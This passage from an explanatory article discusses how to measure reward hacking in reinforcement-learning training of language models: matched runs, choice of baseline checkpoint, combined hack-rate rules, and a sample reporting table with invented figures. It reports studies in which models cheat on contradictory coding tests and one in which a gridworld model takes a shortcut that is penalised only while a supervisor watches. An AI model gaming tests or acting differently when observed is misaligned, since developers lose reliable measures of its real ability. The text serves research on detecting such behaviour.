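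A matched run can also show that the loophole wasn't the only cause. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies two models with different character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. After training on hackable tasks, the first model's hack rate on one coding benchmark was 52 percent and the second's was 13 percent. After standard coding training on tasks not deliberately made hackable, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent. Training on hackable tasks therefore accounts for almost all of the first model's hacking but only about half of the second's.

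Matched runs are especially useful when a loophole stops progress without reversing it. In *Countdown-Code*, true reward fell for two models at about the time they began to cheat, but only levelled off for two others. A model whose score goes from 50 to 60 and stays there has lost nothing relative to its start or its peak. Only a comparison with a run that kept improving would show the progress it missed.

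Two finished models can sometimes stand in for a matched pair when outside researchers can't repeat the training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and finds substantially more hacking by R1-Zero. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek-V3 was also fine-tuned, so it isn't the checkpoint R1-Zero started from. The comparison supports a link between reinforcement learning and hacking, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of runs that differ only in the loophole.

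### More hacking and better performance

A fine-tuning run can raise both the hack count and the true return, so whether it looks harmful can depend on which one is measured. *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses versions of two coding benchmarks in which some tests contradict the task, so a model can pass them only by cheating. The researchers then corrected the tests to measure real ability. Training on hackable tasks made the models cheat more, but it also improved their performance on the corrected version of one benchmark, Impossible-LiveCodeBench. When the researchers mixed in training on the model's written principles, the share of these problems solved by the model with value-grounded rules rose from 66 percent to 82 percent.

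Measured against the starting checkpoint, that result is a clear improvement and not reward hacking. A developer might still refuse to release a model that cheats when it gets the chance. Performance on the other corrected benchmark, Impossible-SWEbench, fell after training on hackable tasks alone, so whether true performance improved also depends on which problems are used to measure it.

The gridworld experiments by Çağatan and Zhao show a similar disagreement. In one environment, a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the visible reward only while a supervisor is present. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter model scored −62.5 on both rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the visible reward to about 40 and the hidden one to about 25, although the researchers had to stop the run before it fully converged. They emphasize the 15-point gap that training created between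 the two rewards. But the hidden reward rose by nearly 90 points, so the run would count as a success if the baseline were the starting checkpoint.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) combines both kinds of test. It classifies a model as reward hacking if hacks outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers falls below half the base model's rate (about 6 percent). The second condition uses the starting model as a baseline but allows the share of correct answers to fall by up to half.

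The combined rule can still disagree with a direct comparison. Suppose the base model solves 12 percent of problems. A trained model that hacks 40 percent and solves 30 percent counts as reward hacking, although it solves more than twice as many as the base model. A trained model that hacks 6 percent and solves 7 percent doesn't count, although it has lost almost half its true performance. The rule works well for its purpose of finding runs dominated by hacking, but not for measuring how training changed true performance.

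A low hack count doesn't guarantee good performance either. Sahoo and Shenk checked whether the case names in their trained model's outputs had a plausible form. On the smaller test set, all 12 names passed, so a hack count based on that check would have been zero, even though accuracy had collapsed.

### What to report

A report on a run should give enough information for readers to make these comparisons themselves. For the invented run at the start of this section, with some further invented details, the main entries could look like this:

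| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reference checkpoint | The model just before reinforcement learning, which solves 50% ± 3 |
| Measure of true reward | Share of 1,000 unseen problems that pass the full tests, with the loophole closed |
| Peak | 70% ± 3 at step 400, chosen on a separate set of problems |
| Final value | 60% ± 3 at step 800 |
| Hack rate | 1% before training and 25% after, as a share of all answers, with the loophole open |
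| Matched run, if available | 75% ± 3 at step 800, with the loophole closed during training |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals, and they cover only the error from using a limited number of problems. With 100 problems instead of 1,000, they would be about three times as wide, and the fall from 70 to 60 could easily be due to chance. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, so the report should also give the number of seeds and the results for each. If people or a language model judged the answers, it should include their error rates on a labelled sample.

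It should also record whether the loophole was open during each measurement. Closing it shows whether the model can still solve the problems, while leaving it open shows what the model does when it can cheat. A developer who plans to use the model where similar loopholes exist needs both measurements. Calculating regret would also require an estimate of the best score any available policy could reach.
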